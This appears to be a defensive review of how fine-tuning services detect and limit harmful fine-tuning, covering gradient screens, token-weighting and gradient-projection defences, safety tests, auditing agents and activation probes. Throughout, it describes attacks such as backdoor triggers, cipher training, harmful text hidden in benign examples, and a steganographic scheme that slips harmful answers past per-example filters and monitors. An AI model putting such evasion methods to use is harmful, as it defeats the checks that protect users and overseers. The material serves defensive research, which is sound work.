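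*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training can begin in a direction that doesn't affect safety and then curve into one that does. Gradient filters miss this, according to the paper, because they assess only the start of training. In its analysis, the loss of safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply that loss by sixteen.

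*GradShield* is open to this criticism, since its proof averages over the whole of training while its practical score uses only the starting weights. Its defence is that the provider tests every model after training, so a poor prediction leads to another round or a rejection. Rescoring the data partway through training might improve the prediction, as it did when Xia and colleagues selected useful data. But the partly trained model must still be safe, because *GradShield* got reliable scores from models later in training only when they had been trained on harmless data alone.

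### Harm spread across harmless data

Screening examples one at a time works best when a few of them cause most of the damage. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found such a case in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on different selections from two harmless datasets and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 5.

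| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Full harmless dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 examples chosen at random | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 examples chosen for their effect | 3.47 | 3.71 |

For comparison, a set of openly harmful examples gave 3.55. *What is in Your Safe Data?* had earlier reported the same pattern for examples chosen in a different way. Both results support using a screen that does not depend on how the text looks.

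*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found, by contrast, that random harmless examples damaged safety about as much as those whose gradients conflicted most or least with safety. The paper concludes that conflicting examples are enough to cause the damage but aren't needed for it. If that is right, detecting harmful examples one by one (pointwise detection) can't solve the whole problem, because no small group of examples is responsible.

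Training data can also appear harmless in a gradient screen yet be unsafe to train on. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) found that training on harmless preference data eroded refusals, even though the data's average gradient had a cosine similarity of only 0.158 with the gradient for answering harmful requests.

A screen could still catch such data despite its low cosine, provided it scores higher than ordinary customer data. The Tulu 3 results also suggest that some of the damage is concentrated in particular examples. Removing a random 20% of the examples didn't consistently make the models safer, but removing the 20% with the highest gradient scores helped in all three. These results still conflict with *When Safety Routing Breaks*, which could be due to differences in models, datasets or length of training. If the damage is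 spread evenly over an upload, no cutoff will separate the examples responsible. The retraining procedure would then end in a rejection, and an honest customer would have no faulty examples to fix.

### Backdoors and ciphers

*GradShield* assumes that the provider's safety test is accurate, and it explicitly excludes backdoors and ciphers. A model with a backdoor, or one trained on a cipher, can refuse ordinary harmful questions but answer the same questions when they contain the trigger or are written in the cipher. Either model could pass the first safety test, and the provider would then release it without scoring the data.

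Lu and colleagues measured how misleading such a test can be by training a model with a backdoor and no defence. Its harmful score was 3.2 on ordinary questions, low enough to reassure most providers, but 65.7 when the questions contained the trigger.

A provider could score every upload, including those that pass the test, with about a quarter more computation on a typical job. But the probe question would contain neither the trigger nor the cipher, so the hidden examples might barely affect its score. Reddy and colleagues point to separate gradient filters designed for backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response. They suggest that future work combine such filters with their own method of calculating gradients, which takes less computation.

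## Limiting what harmful examples can teach during training

A harmful example can pass both a text filter and a gradient screen such as *GradShield*, and the provider will then unknowingly train on it. Some defences are designed for this case and change the training method so that the model learns less from harmful text than from the rest of the upload. An attacker who controls only the data can't disable these defences.

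### Harmful text inside harmless examples

An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, tested two guardrail models, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 and Google's ShieldGemma, on harmful questions and answers from two datasets. On both datasets, each guardrail blocked substantially fewer of them inside harmless maths examples than on their own. In *Virus*, by contrast, joining harmful text to a maths problem got only slightly more of it past Llama Guard 2. An and colleagues call their test a stress test and don't claim that such examples evade every detector.

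A filter keeps or deletes each example as a whole, so when an example has both harmful and harmless parts, the filter can't delete only the harmful part. A defence applied during training can treat the two parts differently.

### Comparing a safe and an unsafe model

An and colleagues propose Dual-Reference supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a defence that evaluates each token separately. The provider needs two reference models, its ordinary safety-trained model and a copy that it has deliberately made unsafe by training it on known harmful examples. Both models assign similar probabilities to the tokens of a harmless answer, but the unsafe copy assigns much higher probabilities to the tokens of a harmful one.

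A control function, η, turns this difference into a number between −1 and 1. If the safe model gives a token the probability p and the unsafe copy gives it n, then:

η = 1 − 4 × min(p / (p + n), 0.5)

The method multiplies what the model learns from the token by about (1 − η)/2. The full formula has one more setting, which An and colleagues keep so small that it hardly changes the result. The table shows the calculation for two invented tokens.

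| Token | p | n | p / (p + n) | η | Learning compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number in a maths answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −1 | 100% |
| First word of a harmful answer | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 4% |

The transition between these cases is gradual. If the unsafe copy assigns a token three times the probability that the safe model does, η is 0 and the model learns from that token at half strength.

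Constrained SFT, an earlier method from Qi and colleagues' 2024 work on shallow safety training, strongly limits how much training can change the first few tokens of every answer, where harmful training does most of its damage. It works less well when the harmful text starts later in the answer, whereas Dual-Reference SFT does not rely on a fixed position.

In the main experiments, An and colleagues used no filter, and every training example contained some harmful text. These results are for examples that combined a harmless maths problem with text from a set of openly harmful examples.

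| Model | Harmful score, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful score, Constrained SFT | Harmful score, Dual-Reference SFT | Maths accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Maths accuracy, Dual-Reference SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.2 | 20.3 | 1.3 | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 81.2 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 91.5 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 63.4% | 64.5% |

Only two of the paper's nine combinations of model and data reached the harmful scores of 1 to 3 that it highlights, both on Llama 2, the oldest of the three models. When the harmless part was a dialogue to summarise, the scores ranged from 40.9 to 75.4. Dual-Reference SFT did much better on uploads of openly harmful examples with nothing harmless around them, where scores were 1.8 to 3.9 on one dataset and 8.8 to 17.0 on BeaverTails.

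A real attacker would probably make only part of an upload harmful. On the Qwen model, when 5% of the examples contained harmful text, the defence lowered the harmful score from 51.5 to 29.6. At 1%, it lowered the score from 31.8 to 16.3. Maths accuracy dropped by less than two points in both cases. In a backdoor version of the attack, the defended models scored below 1 on ordinary harmful questions but between 19.6 and 49.1 when the trigger was present.

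The defence takes little compute. An and colleagues made the unsafe copy with 2,500 harmful examples in about a minute on four high-end graphics processors, and running roughly 8,000 customer examples through the reference models took another 52 seconds. Fewer harmful examples would also work. In a test on BeaverTails, the harmful score was 14.3 with 2,500 examples, 15.1 with 500 and 19.8 with 250.

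The kinds of harm those examples cover matter more. If the unsafe copy has not learned a certain kind of harm, both references will assign its tokens about the same probability, and the model will learn them at nearly full strength. Examples made with a similarity loss may cause a related problem, although An and colleagues didn't test any. Both references could assign equally low probabilities to the strange words in such an example, and η would then treat those words as safe. The references would probably still differ on the parts of the answer that show willingness to help.

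### Removing the conflict with safety

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, correct the customer's whole update instead of looking for harmful tokens. At each training step, their method calculates one gradient on a batch of the customer's examples (g_c) and another on a batch of the provider's safety examples (g_s). If the dot product of the two is negative, a step that helps with the customer's data would make the model less safe. *SafeGrad* then removes the conflicting part:

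g′ = g_c − (g_c · g_s / |g_s|²) g_s

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_c = (1, −5) and g_s = (1, 1). The dot product is −4 and the squared length of g_s is 2, so the formula subtracts −2 × (1, 1) and gives g′ = (3, −3). Because g′ is perpendicular to g_s, a small step no longer affects safety, to a first approximation. *SafeGrad* then adds g_s so the step also makes the model safer. The table shows the effect of each choice at a step size of 0.01.

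| Gradient used for the step | Value | Change in customer's loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's gradient alone | (1, −5) | −0.26 | +0.04 |
| Customer's plus safety gradient | (2, −4) | −0.22 | +0.02 |
| Customer's gradient after removal | (3, −3) | −0.18 | 0 |
| After removal, plus safety gradient | (4, −2) | −0.14 | −0.02 |

The second row shows why mixing safety examples into the customer's data can fail. The safety gradient offsets only part of the conflict, and an upload with more harmful examples needs a larger offset. In Yi and colleagues' experiments with safety examples mixed in, the harmful score was 3.1 when 5% of the upload was harmful and 37.5 when 25% was.

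*SafeGrad* also changes how the provider measures safety. It penalises the model when its probabilities for every possible next token on harmful questions drift from those of the original safety-trained model. Training on written refusals to the same questions teaches the model to produce those particular words. With ten safety examples, *SafeGrad*'s method gave a harmful score of 4.6, compared with 31.5 for written refusals.

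Most experiments fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mainly film reviews to classify by sentiment. When 5% to 25% of the examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning gave harmful scores of 34.9 to 54.1, and *SafeGrad* kept them between 3.3 and 4.4. *SafeGrad*'s average accuracy on the reviews was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. Its average harmful score was 2.9 on a Llama 3 model and 5.8 on a Qwen 2.5 model. These runs used 100 safety examples, though 20 worked equally well.

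*SafeGrad*'s protection used about 3.8 times the resources of ordinary fine-tuning, measured as graphics memory multiplied by time. A lighter version that trains on written refusals used about twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning. With 20% of the upload harmful, the lighter version scored 11.7 and the full version 4.4, while mixing in safety examples without removing the conflict scored 32.7. Removing the conflict therefore seems to account for much of the improvement, but none of the paper's ablations tests the new safety measure without that removal.

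These tests used plain harmful examples, not ones altered to pass a filter as in *Virus*. Examples made with a similarity loss should often produce the same conflict with the safety gradient, but the conflict is weak even with plain examples. The average cosine between the two gradients was −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16, an angle of about 99 degrees, when all of it was. A shift of about ten degrees toward the safety gradient would be enough to hide the conflict.

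The earlier argument from *Safety Anchor* that harmful training can get around any limited set of guarded directions also applies to *SafeGrad*. *SafeGrad* has an advantage over a single check before training because it recalculates the safety gradient at every step, but it still accounts for only the kinds of harm that its safety examples cover.

### Giving suspicious examples less weight

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the Bayesian Data Scheduler, which reduces the influence of whole examples. During training, it infers how safe each example is. It needs a set of harmful questions with safe answers, but no harmful answers.

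The model trains on the safe answers and the customer's data together, and every customer example begins with the same weight. As the model learns the safe answers, harmful answers become harder for it to predict, so they have a higher loss than harmless ones. After each step, the scheduler lowers the weight of an example whose loss is above the weighted average and raises the weight of one whose loss is below it. If sᵢ is the example's share of the total weight and ℓᵢ is its loss, its weight moves in proportion to:

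−sᵢ (ℓᵢ − weighted average loss)

Suppose three examples have equal shares and losses of 1, 1 and 4. The average loss is 2, so the first two weights rise by 1/3 and the last falls by 2/3, before the scheduler multiplies these changes by the step size. The model then learns less from the last example, which tends to keep its loss high, so its weight falls further. The scheduler adds a little random noise to each step. In theory, this makes the final weights a sample from the plausible answers rather than a single best guess, which is the Bayesian part of the method.

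When Hu and colleagues had the scheduler set each example's weight from its own loss alone, without comparing it with an average, the scheduler lowered the weights of harmless and harmful examples alike, and the model learned the customer's task poorly.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B, 1,000 customer examples of film-review classification and 1,000 safe examples. With 20% of the upload harmful, the harmful score fell from 61.7 under ordinary fine-tuning to 1.3, and accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.7%. The score was 1.5 with 90% harmful and 1.8 when the whole upload was harmful, though that last run used 5,000 safe examples. With 10% harmful, the score was 1.3 on a Gemma 2 model and 0.9 on a Qwen 2 model. As few as 100 safe examples kept the score below 2 on Llama.

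Every training step processes safe examples as well as the customer's, which adds computation. The default version otherwise stores only one extra number per customer example, but it has to infer the weights again for each upload. Another version trains a small network of 125 million parameters to assign the weights. When the researchers applied this network to new data without retraining it, the harmful score was 2.5 on more film reviews and 2.8 on news articles.

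Hu and colleagues also tried harmful examples from sources unlike the provider's safe data, and examples with an added instruction that gave the model a new identity. The harmful score stayed between 0.8 and 1.9. These tests are broader than those in *SafeGrad*, but they don't include examples altered to evade a filter. A long harmless answer containing a little harmful text could be a problem, because its average loss might look ordinary.

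Honest customers' hardest or most unusual examples may also have a high loss, so the scheduler could reduce the weight of the cases these customers most want the model to learn. Accuracy held up in the experiments, but average accuracy can hide poor results on rare cases.

### Blocking updates from known kinds of harm

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind *Virus*, presents a stricter approach. The researchers designed it for companies that release a model's weights but can protect one small component from tampering. A fine-tuning service could protect that component more easily, because its customers never receive the weights.

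The component sits after the model's last layer and takes as input the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model has computed for the text. Beforehand, the provider runs known harmful examples through the model and finds directions along which their hidden states are close to zero. For each new example, the component measures the fraction of the hidden state's length that lies in those directions.

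Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the harmful examples use only the first. A new state of (5, 0) has nothing in the unused direction, so its ratio is 0. A state of (3, 4) has length 5 and extends 4 in the unused direction, so its ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If the threshold is 0.1, the component blocks the gradient from the first example, and the layers before the component learn nothing from that example. The second example trains the model as usual.

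The strict version sets the threshold at the highest ratio among the provider's harmful reference examples, so it blocks all of them. The researchers tested it on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B with three harmful datasets. Harmful training raised the unprotected models' scores to between 21.5 and 78. With the component in place, scores stayed exactly at their pre-attack values, between 1 and 7.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the provider's reference set covered the attacker's training data. If the component blocks every example in an upload, the trainable layers receive no update and the score can't change. The tests show that the block works, but they give little evidence of how it handles harmful examples unlike those in the reference set. *Gradient Immunity* acknowledges that examples that escape the block can gradually weaken it against the others.

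The strict threshold also blocks some safe data. It let through every safe example in tests with two of the datasets, but with BeaverTails it let through only 79% for Qwen and 69% for Llama. In an upload of 1,000 similar safe examples, about 210 would teach Qwen nothing, and about 310 would teach Llama nothing.

More general instructions passed when the researchers loosened the threshold to block 95% of the BeaverTails reference examples. On Qwen, 98% to 100% passed, and on Llama, more than 75% did. A company that trains a model to safely answer questions about abuse or self-harm would probably lose more of its data than one that trains a model to sort film reviews.

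### Choosing between the methods

A provider choosing a method should first consider which examples its own filter is likely to miss. If the main risk is harmful text inside useful examples, Dual-Reference SFT has the most relevant evidence, though it left high scores on newer models. If the filter misses plain harmful examples in unpredictable amounts, *SafeGrad* and the Bayesian Data Scheduler have better results. The scheduler also has evidence from uploads that were almost entirely harmful. *Gradient Immunity* suits a provider that has a good collection of examples of the harm it expects and can accept losing some safe data.

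The methods also need different data. *SafeGrad* and the scheduler need harmful questions with safe behaviour to copy, while Dual-Reference SFT and *Gradient Immunity* need harmful answers. A small provider may find it easier to collect refusals than to build and secure a set of harmful answers or an unsafe copy of its model.

As with *GradShield*, a provider can use these methods without telling the uploader. An honest customer therefore won't know that the method discounted some of the data, and may just find that the model learned the task badly. The provider could record which examples the method discounted and have staff review uploads with many of them.

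Readers can't choose among these methods by comparing their published scores, because the papers used different uploads and starting models. The scheduler's score was 1.3, *SafeGrad*'s was 4.4, and Dual-Reference SFT's on Qwen was 33.3 (lower is better). The first two scores come from uploads in which 20% of the examples were plainly harmful, while the third comes from an upload in which every example mixed harmful text with harmless text. Yi and colleagues and An and colleagues started with models already safety-trained by their developers, while Hu and colleagues did the safety training themselves.

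Each group also used a different model to judge the answers. An and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, Yi and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, and Hu and colleagues used the moderation model released with BeaverTails. The last two groups took their attack data, safety data and test questions from versions of BeaverTails, which probably made the attacks easier to defend against.

All three groups tested Lisa, an older defence that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, so its scores show how much results depend on the test setup. When 10% of a film-review upload was harmful, Lisa scored 26.8 on Yi and colleagues' Gemma model. In Hu and colleagues' tests with the same task and share, it scored 23.7 on Llama 2 and 9.5 on Qwen 2. On An and colleagues' openly harmful data, it scored 60.9, but only 17.8 when they raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training.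 That routine setting changed the score by 43 points, far more than the gap between the scheduler and *SafeGrad*.

None of the three papers compares its method with the other two, so a provider would need to test them side by side. The provider should use the model it plans to sell, keep the uploads, training schedule and judges the same for every method, and repeat each run. The uploads should include plain harmful examples, harmful text inside harmless examples, examples altered with a similarity loss, and harmless customer data alone. The provider should give less weight to low scores on plain harmful examples than to scores on uploads that pass its own filter.

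## Checking the trained model

A provider can filter an upload, limit what the model learns from it, and still end up with a model that helps the customer do harm. Testing the trained model gives the provider another chance to detect this before release. The test would be necessary even if the filter judged every example correctly, because examples can together teach something that none of them contains alone.

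### Harmless examples that add up to harm

Most filters judge each training example on its own. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that no such filter can be sufficient. They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o so that ordinary variation in its harmless-looking replies encoded the answers to harmful questions. The training examples followed OpenAI's usage policies, and the untuned model could plausibly have written the replies. A filter that rejected one of these examples would have to reject the same example from an honest customer. Judging single examples more accurately doesn't help, because the harmful information is in a pattern across many of them.

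The researchers tested the model on new multiple-choice questions about explosive devices and copyright infringement. It correctly answered 98.4% of the explosives questions and all of the copyright questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They then added two monitors that read each exchange separately, one looking for policy violations and the other for anything suspicious. With both monitors on, two versions of the attack still scored between 82% and 100%, while two older attacks that relied on encoded text fell to between 16% and 34%. When the training data contained no harmful text, the scores before monitoring were between 69% and 98%.

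All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Picking one of four options conveys at most two bits, far less than a set of written instructions. The researchers also kept only questions where several leading models agreed on the answer, so the scores show that the model could pass on what it knew, but not that it could solve hard problems this way. Davies and colleagues outline but did not test a version for free-form answers, and they don't consider their attack the most practical one available.

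Their argument also covers only detectors that judge one item at a time. A detector that compared many examples might find the pattern. The researchers built a variant meant to make such comparisons harder, and the model learned it with little loss of accuracy, but they did not test the variant against a detector that compares examples.

### Tests before release

Microsoft and OpenAI both test a customer's model after training it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model, as it does when testing its own base models, and looks for the same four kinds of harm as in its data check. It keeps only a record of whether the model passed. If the model produces harmful content too often, the customer can't deploy it and doesn't pay for the training run.

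The documentation doesn't explain how Microsoft generates these conversations. Microsoft's separate tool for testing customers' applications uses one GPT-4o model to attack the application and another to label the answers, and the fine-tuning check may work similarly. The documentation names only models from the GPT-4 generation, but in April 2026 Microsoft (2026) was expanding fine-tuning for o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, so the description may be out of date.

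According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each new model for 13 categories of harm, including advice on committing illegal acts, which is not one of Microsoft's four. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed.

A job log that a customer posted in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* shows that OpenAI first creates the model and then evaluates it against its usage policies. The test's name, "refusals_v3", suggests that it measures whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

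A general safety test can miss harm that appears only under particular conditions, as it does in Lu and colleagues' backdoored model. A model like the one Davies and colleagues trained could also pass the test, because a judge who reads its replies sees nothing harmful in them.

A failure threshold can also hide a model that fails every question on one subject. If a category has 200 test questions and the provider allows 5% of the answers to fail, a model that gives harmful answers to all eight questions about one poison, and to no others, passes with a failure rate of 4%. A test can also miss harm that falls outside its categories. Microsoft's four categories are violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, so a test limited to them might not count help with a phishing email.

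### What false failures cost

These tests also block harmless models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a model failed OpenAI's safety tests even though an earlier model, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. A reply in the thread says that OpenAI has rolled out an update to prevent this, and that the customer might have to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job.

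The test can also break down. The customer who posted the job log had completed three training runs on two base models. After each run, the safety test stopped with an internal error on all three of its attempts, so the customer could not tell whether the models were usable. According to the same post, several users had reported this failure in February 2026 with unrelated, harmless datasets.

Customers lose time and money when a model fails the check falsely. One customer complained in *Fine-tuning blocked* that they had invested in a dataset and OpenAI blocked it a month later. A false failure will hurt OpenAI's customers more as the service closes, because they may not have time to try again.

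Some customers can't fix the problem by changing their data. Ayala's organisation needed the flagged examples in her rejected file to train a classifier. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that approval did not affect the check on training data.

Ordinary instruction data can also weaken a model's safety, so when a model trained on honest data fails the check, the failure may be real. A provider should block such a model whatever the customer intended, but it has no reason to treat the customer as an attacker.

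### An agent that investigates each job

A general safety test uses much the same questions for every model. An investigator who had read the training data could choose questions to suit it. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (October 2025) uses an AI agent for this work, meaning a language model that can use software tools over many steps. The researchers gave the agent, Claude Sonnet 4, instructions for the task but did not train it for the task.

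The agent could inspect the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. Its tools let it:

- read individual training examples, or have other models summarise the whole dataset in sections;
- put the same question to both models and compare the answers;
- run a standard test of 330 harmful questions, or adapt that test to an attack it suspected;
- write and run code, for example to decode text.

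It used these tools in any order until it had enough evidence, then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10 with reasons. A score of 0 to 2 meant minimal risk, and 9 or 10 meant critical risk. Its instructions were to consider whether harmful answers were specific enough to be useful and whether the harm extended beyond one subject. The provider chooses a cutoff and treats any job that scores at or above it as an attack.

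The researchers made 13 models through OpenAI's service. Eight came from published attacks:

- two that weakened refusals when a particular instruction was present;
- two that used encoded text;
- one in which 1% of the data carried the attack;
- one trained on insecure code, and another in which a trigger activated the effect of that code;
- one trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model.

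The other five models were trained on harmless data. Two used general instruction datasets, and the other three used protein data, Kashmiri text, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless jobs per set.

The table shows the share of attack audits in which the agent detected the attack, at three false-positive rates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless audits that the agent wrongly flags.

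| Tools available to the agent | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, both models and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
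| The same, plus summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent detected 19.4% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate with only the standard test, which is the closest of these to the checks that providers document. It detected 47.7% when it could also read the data, question both models and adapt the test. The agent learned what to ask by reading the data. For instance, it worked out both encodings from the examples and used them to get harmful answers that the standard test would have missed.

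The best result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate, used a cutoff of 9, but it is less reliable than it looks. At that rate, the agent can wrongly flag only one of the 100 harmless audits. Without the ability to run code, it detected 4.2% at the same rate, yet the two sets of tools performed almost equally at 5% false positives. Running code therefore probably doesn't explain the 52-point difference. More likely, a few harmless audits with very high scores raised the cutoff for one set of tools but not the other. The researchers also compared the tools and chose the cutoff on the same 13 models, which tends to inflate the best result. About 60% detection at 5% false positives is the steadier estimate.

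One false positive in 100 audits would be consistent with a true rate from nearly 0% to about 5%, even if every audit had examined a different job. These audits covered only five harmless jobs, so they provide little evidence about the range of data that honest customers upload.

Some of the high scores for harmless jobs had a reasonable basis. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful questions, although its answers were not very helpful or coherent. But the agent scored the protein model highly because it mistook the training data for false medical information. A stronger agent may not prevent these high scores because, as the researchers point out, a capable auditor can get harmful answers out of a harmless model too.

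The agent detected every kind of attack at least once, but it did worst on the number sequences, where the data contained almost no clue. The eight attacks did not include the one from Davies and colleagues, and none used a similarity loss. The researchers tried to distract the agent with irrelevant training data and failed, though they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

The researchers improved detection by having ten agents audit a job separately, then giving their findings to another agent, which investigated further and set the final score. Using only the training data and both models, this arrangement detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single audit of this kind cost about $1 and took several minutes. Ten audits and a final review would therefore cost more than $10 per job, but less than a tenth of the $120 that the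 average training job cost.

### Ten thousand jobs

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a provider audits 10,000 jobs, of which 10 are attacks. At the study's best rates, the agent flags 56.2% of the attacks and 1% of the honest jobs:

attacks flagged = 0.562 × 10 ≈ 6

honest jobs flagged = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

Only 6 of the provider's roughly 106 flagged jobs are attacks, and another 4 attacks go undetected. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of attacks.

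| Attacks among 10,000 jobs | Honest jobs flagged | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Share of flagged jobs that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 6 | 4 | 5% |
| 100 | 99 | 56 | 44 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 562 | 438 | 86% |

No provider appears to have published how common attacks are, so outsiders can't tell which row is realistic. If the false-positive rate is actually 5%, the first row would have about 500 flagged honest jobs instead of 100, and only about 1% of the flagged jobs would be attacks.

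If errors were independent, only one honest job in the first row and three of the ten attacks would still be flagged after a second audit at the same cutoff. A second audit would probably clear fewer honest jobs than that, because the same feature of a dataset can mislead both audits. An agent that mistakes protein data for medical misinformation once may well do so again.

In the first row, a provider that blocked every flagged job would turn away about 17 honest customers for each attacker. The same result is manageable if staff review flagged jobs before blocking them. At half an hour per job, 106 reviews would take 53 hours, and reviewers could start from the agent's written evidence.

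### Monitoring a model in use

An attacker who has hidden a trigger or a code from every test still has to use it to get anything from the model. Monitoring can therefore catch attacks that every test before release missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, individual users may lose access after suspicious activity involving biology or chemistry. OpenAI also says that an organisation that repeatedly violates its policies can lose access altogether.

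A monitor that reads only text has the same weakness as a training-data filter. Davies and colleagues' model got its answers past two such monitors. *Trojan-Speak* got encoded harmful text past several classifiers at least 99% of the time, and its models kept most of their capability.

Harmful content hidden in the text may still be detectable in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in these activations. To answer an encoded question about a weapon, the model has to interpret the question, so its activations may represent the weapon even though no readable word refers to it. In *Trojan-Speak*'s experiments, probes separated harmful from harmless content well when the model understood the encoding, and the paper concludes that probes can make monitoring substantially more robust.

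*Trojan-Speak* does not settle how often probes raise false alarms or whether they detect unfamiliar encodings. It cites an earlier benchmark in which probes did well against ciphers, but only after training on the same family of cipher. It also cites work in which attackers altered a model's activations so that a set of detectors went from catching every harmful case to catching none. According to the paper, Anthropic's newer version of Constitutional Classifiers uses probes for a first screening, and a language model that reads the text then decides whether to block it.

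Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the activations, so a probe trained on the provider's original model may be less accurate on a customer's version. The provider should check the probe on each fine-tuned model, or at least on a sample of them.

Probes might also help against the attack from Davies and colleagues, who suspect that their model works out the answer as usual and learns only a new way to express it. If so, the answer should be present in the activations. But the probe would have to distinguish a model that is answering a harmful question from one that has only read it, as a content-moderation model would. Neither paper tested this.

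### The order of checks and what should block release

The cheapest checks should come first, and each later check should look for what the earlier ones miss.

| Stage | Check | Result that stops the job |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Text filter on the upload | Flagged examples that staff can't explain by the customer's purpose |
| After training | General safety test on the new and original models | Too many harmful answers in any category, confirmed by a second run |
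| Before release | Auditing agent with access to the data and both models | Harmful help that a reviewer can reproduce and the original model doesn't give |
| In use | Text monitor and activation probes | Confirmed harmful use |

The filter runs on the data alone, so it can save the cost of a training run. Some customers have a good reason to upload harmful text, and staff should be able to approve a classifier project like Ayala's. A model trained on approved data should still go through the later tests.

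The general safety test comes before the audit because a model that clearly fails the test doesn't need an audit. The provider can instead use a gradient screen such as *GradShield* to remove the examples responsible and train again. Every model that passes should be audited, since the audit is meant to find attacks that the test misses. Auditing only models with suspicious test results would miss most of these attacks.

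A high score from the agent should only delay release until someone has reviewed the job. The reviewer should put the agent's most damaging questions to both the original and the fine-tuned model several times. If the fine-tuned model reliably gives usable harmful help, in plain text or in code, and the original doesn't, the provider should block release. If both do, the agent has found a weakness in the provider's own model, which the provider needs to fix without blaming the customer.

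A test that ends in an error should also delay release, because a missing result isn't a pass. The provider should repeat the test at its own expense and tell the customer that the fault is not in the data.
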